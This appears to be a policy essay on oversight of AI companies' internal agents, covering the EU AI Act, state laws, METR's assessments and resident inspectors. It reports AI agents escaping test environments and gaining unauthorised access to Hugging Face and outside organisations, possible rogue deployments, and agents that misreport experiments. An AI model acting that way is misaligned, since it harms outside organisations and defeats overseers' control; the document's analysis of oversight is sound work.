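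*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains how internal systems differ from customer products. Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers may use "helpful-only" versions that try to comply with any request. Internal agents can also have permissions that no customer's agent has, such as permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. An inspector who tested the public product would learn little about what the same model does with those permissions.

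When a public product fails, customers complain and journalists write about it. Anyone on X could read Grok's antisemitic replies, for example. If an internal agent deletes an employee's files or misreports an experiment, employees may be the only people who notice, and the company decides whether to tell anyone else. The effects could still reach the public later, because companies use internal systems to build their next products.

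Internal systems also change without a release date. A company that sells access to a model has to keep it fairly stable for customers, but it can retrain an internal model on its own code one week and connect it to a new tool the next. Staff may also start using an experimental model every day without anyone deciding to deploy it. An assessment from January can therefore be out of date by March.

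### What the law now requires

Kwon and Casper examined the law as it stood in January 2026. They argue that the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment because it applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use". The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but in their view a company that uses AI to speed up work on commercial products can't rely on that exemption.

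Kwon and Casper's reading is reasonable, but developers might still avoid the duties in two ways. The Act's definition covers a company's own use in the EU, and most of the leading developers do much of their research elsewhere. Recital 97, on which Kwon and Casper partly rely, says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company would struggle to argue that an agent writing the code for its products is inessential, but might succeed with one that only runs early experiments.

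Kwon and Casper's paper is now out of date on enforcement. It describes a circular problem, in which a regulator needs information to show that the law covers a system but can't demand the information until it has shown this. Since August the AI Office has been able to demand information and access before opening a formal investigation, which makes the problem less severe in the EU. The Office still has to know what to ask for. According to Kwon and Casper, a developer must give the Office a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when the model goes on the market. For a purely internal model, the Office mainly gets a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

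California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same. Both laws also call for developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". The states receive the summaries without the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking the summaries. New York has opened a register that will identify large developers but not their internal models. The annual audits that Illinois adopted in July could provide an independent check from 2028 if the auditors look at internal systems.

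### METR's access to four companies

Some developers have voluntarily shown outsiders more than these laws require. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, in early 2026, of the risks from internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. The evidence included incidents that companies had reported privately to METR, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

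METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard for the company to stop.

METR assessed each company's use of AI over a period, rather than one model at its launch, and designed the exercise to be repeatable. This suits internal systems, which may never have a launch. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they could withhold their own non-public information. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit certain reports for approval.

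METR acknowledges the pilot's limits. Any company could leave without public notice before it approved the use of its information, so a company that disliked the findings could have dropped out without readers knowing it had taken part. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details. METR mentioned these changes only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

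METR also held back to preserve its relationships with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices may not have changed them. But a report that avoids comparisons is little help to a regulator with few inspectors who has to decide which company to visit first.

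The terms of access also vary by project. In a September summary of its work on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

### How fast was Anthropic's research going?

METR's next project at Anthropic was narrower and more in-depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

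Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, but was very unsure.

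A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. According to Cotra's (2026) summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

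In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR read both the public and private versions of the report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

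The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

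As with the miscounted survey answer in the February report, METR found the problem because it had material that the public lacked. Readers of METR's findings now lack material too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

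Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason has some merit, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. But it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a regulator, who could read it under a duty of secrecy.

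Anthropic also had some control over what METR could study. It could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

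### The incidents of summer 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These incidents qualify Kwon and Casper's claim that internal systems give outsiders no signals. Outsiders can learn of an internal failure when it harms somebody else, but they may still not notice when an agent damages only its developer's own systems.

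Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's later questions suggest what was missing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A company can describe its best-known incident in detail without revealing how many others it found or how hard it looked for them.

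On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because both happened during tests and the Act exempts research and testing before a model or system goes on the market or into service. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code of practice supports this view, since it calls for developers to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle". But the code is guidance on complying with the Act and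 can't extend it to activities the Act exempts.

Much may depend on whether each model was already on the market at the time. If it was, the developer would find it harder to argue that the test came before release. The exemption doesn't cover real-world trials, but that probably won't help the Commission, because the Act defines these as planned tests for gathering data, and an agent's unplanned escape doesn't fit that definition well.

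If the companies' lawyers are right, the AI Office could examine how a developer manages the risks of its released models but might have no authority over the test environments where these incidents began. Its power to enter offices would not help much, since it covers only premises in the EU. In November three campaign groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers say about their computing power and test results. Uuk reports that the groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

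### Inspectors with a desk at the AI company

Kwon and Casper contrast AI regulation with the oversight of American nuclear plants, where inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. Its long-standing rules require plants to give inspectors an office and the same access as regular employees, and forbid plant staff from telling others that an inspector has arrived. The Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside AI companies is similar.

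A resident inspector at Anthropic could have compared the private risk report with the public version before publication and asked why the company dropped the check on computing power. After an agent escaped from a test, a resident could make sure the company kept the logs, whereas the French inspectors arrived after the gendarmerie had removed its software. A resident would also learn when a new model became available to most staff, a date the public seldom knows. And the company could not quietly withdraw from a legally required inspection the way it could from METR's pilot.

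Resident inspectors would still need a way to find systems that nobody tells them about, and records of computing use would be a good place to start. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. In one study, software identified AI training from such indicators with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against a company that disguises its work. An inspector could ask the developer to account for every large block of computing time. That check would miss a small agent with dangerous permissions, so the inspector should also ask for a list of agents and what each can change.

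Resident inspectors may come to see things as the company does, as critics say bank examiners do. Even an independent-minded resident can miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had developed over years while NRC resident inspectors were at the plant.

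Nuclear inspectors can also check a plant against its licence and a design that changes slowly. An AI developer has no licence, writes its own safety policy and may change its internal agents every day. Until the law sets clearer standards, a resident inspector could check whether the company follows its own policy and reports incidents accurately, but would often have no rule to cite against a dangerous practice.

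Resident inspectors could also leak trade secrets. They would see the research methods that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, which rivals would pay well to learn. The NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, which helps prevent regulatory capture, but moving inspectors between AI developers would increase the risk of leaks. A regulator could instead move them to other work after a few years and temporarily bar them from industry jobs, although that would make it harder to recruit people with the right skills.

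Staffing would limit the scheme too. METR needed about 27 weeks of full-time work to study one question at one company. Placing two resident inspectors at each of the four companies in METR's pilot would take eight people, more than a fifth of the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit. A regulator could save some of this effort with permanent remote access to the logs and visits to talk to staff, since most of the evidence at an AI company is digital. Resident inspectors would learn more from everyday conversations, but they make the most sense at the few developers whose internal agents could do the most damage.

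The EU's AI Office has no right to station anyone in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. California could pass a law giving its own inspectors that right. The state already receives developers' quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and a resident inspector could check them against the companies' records.
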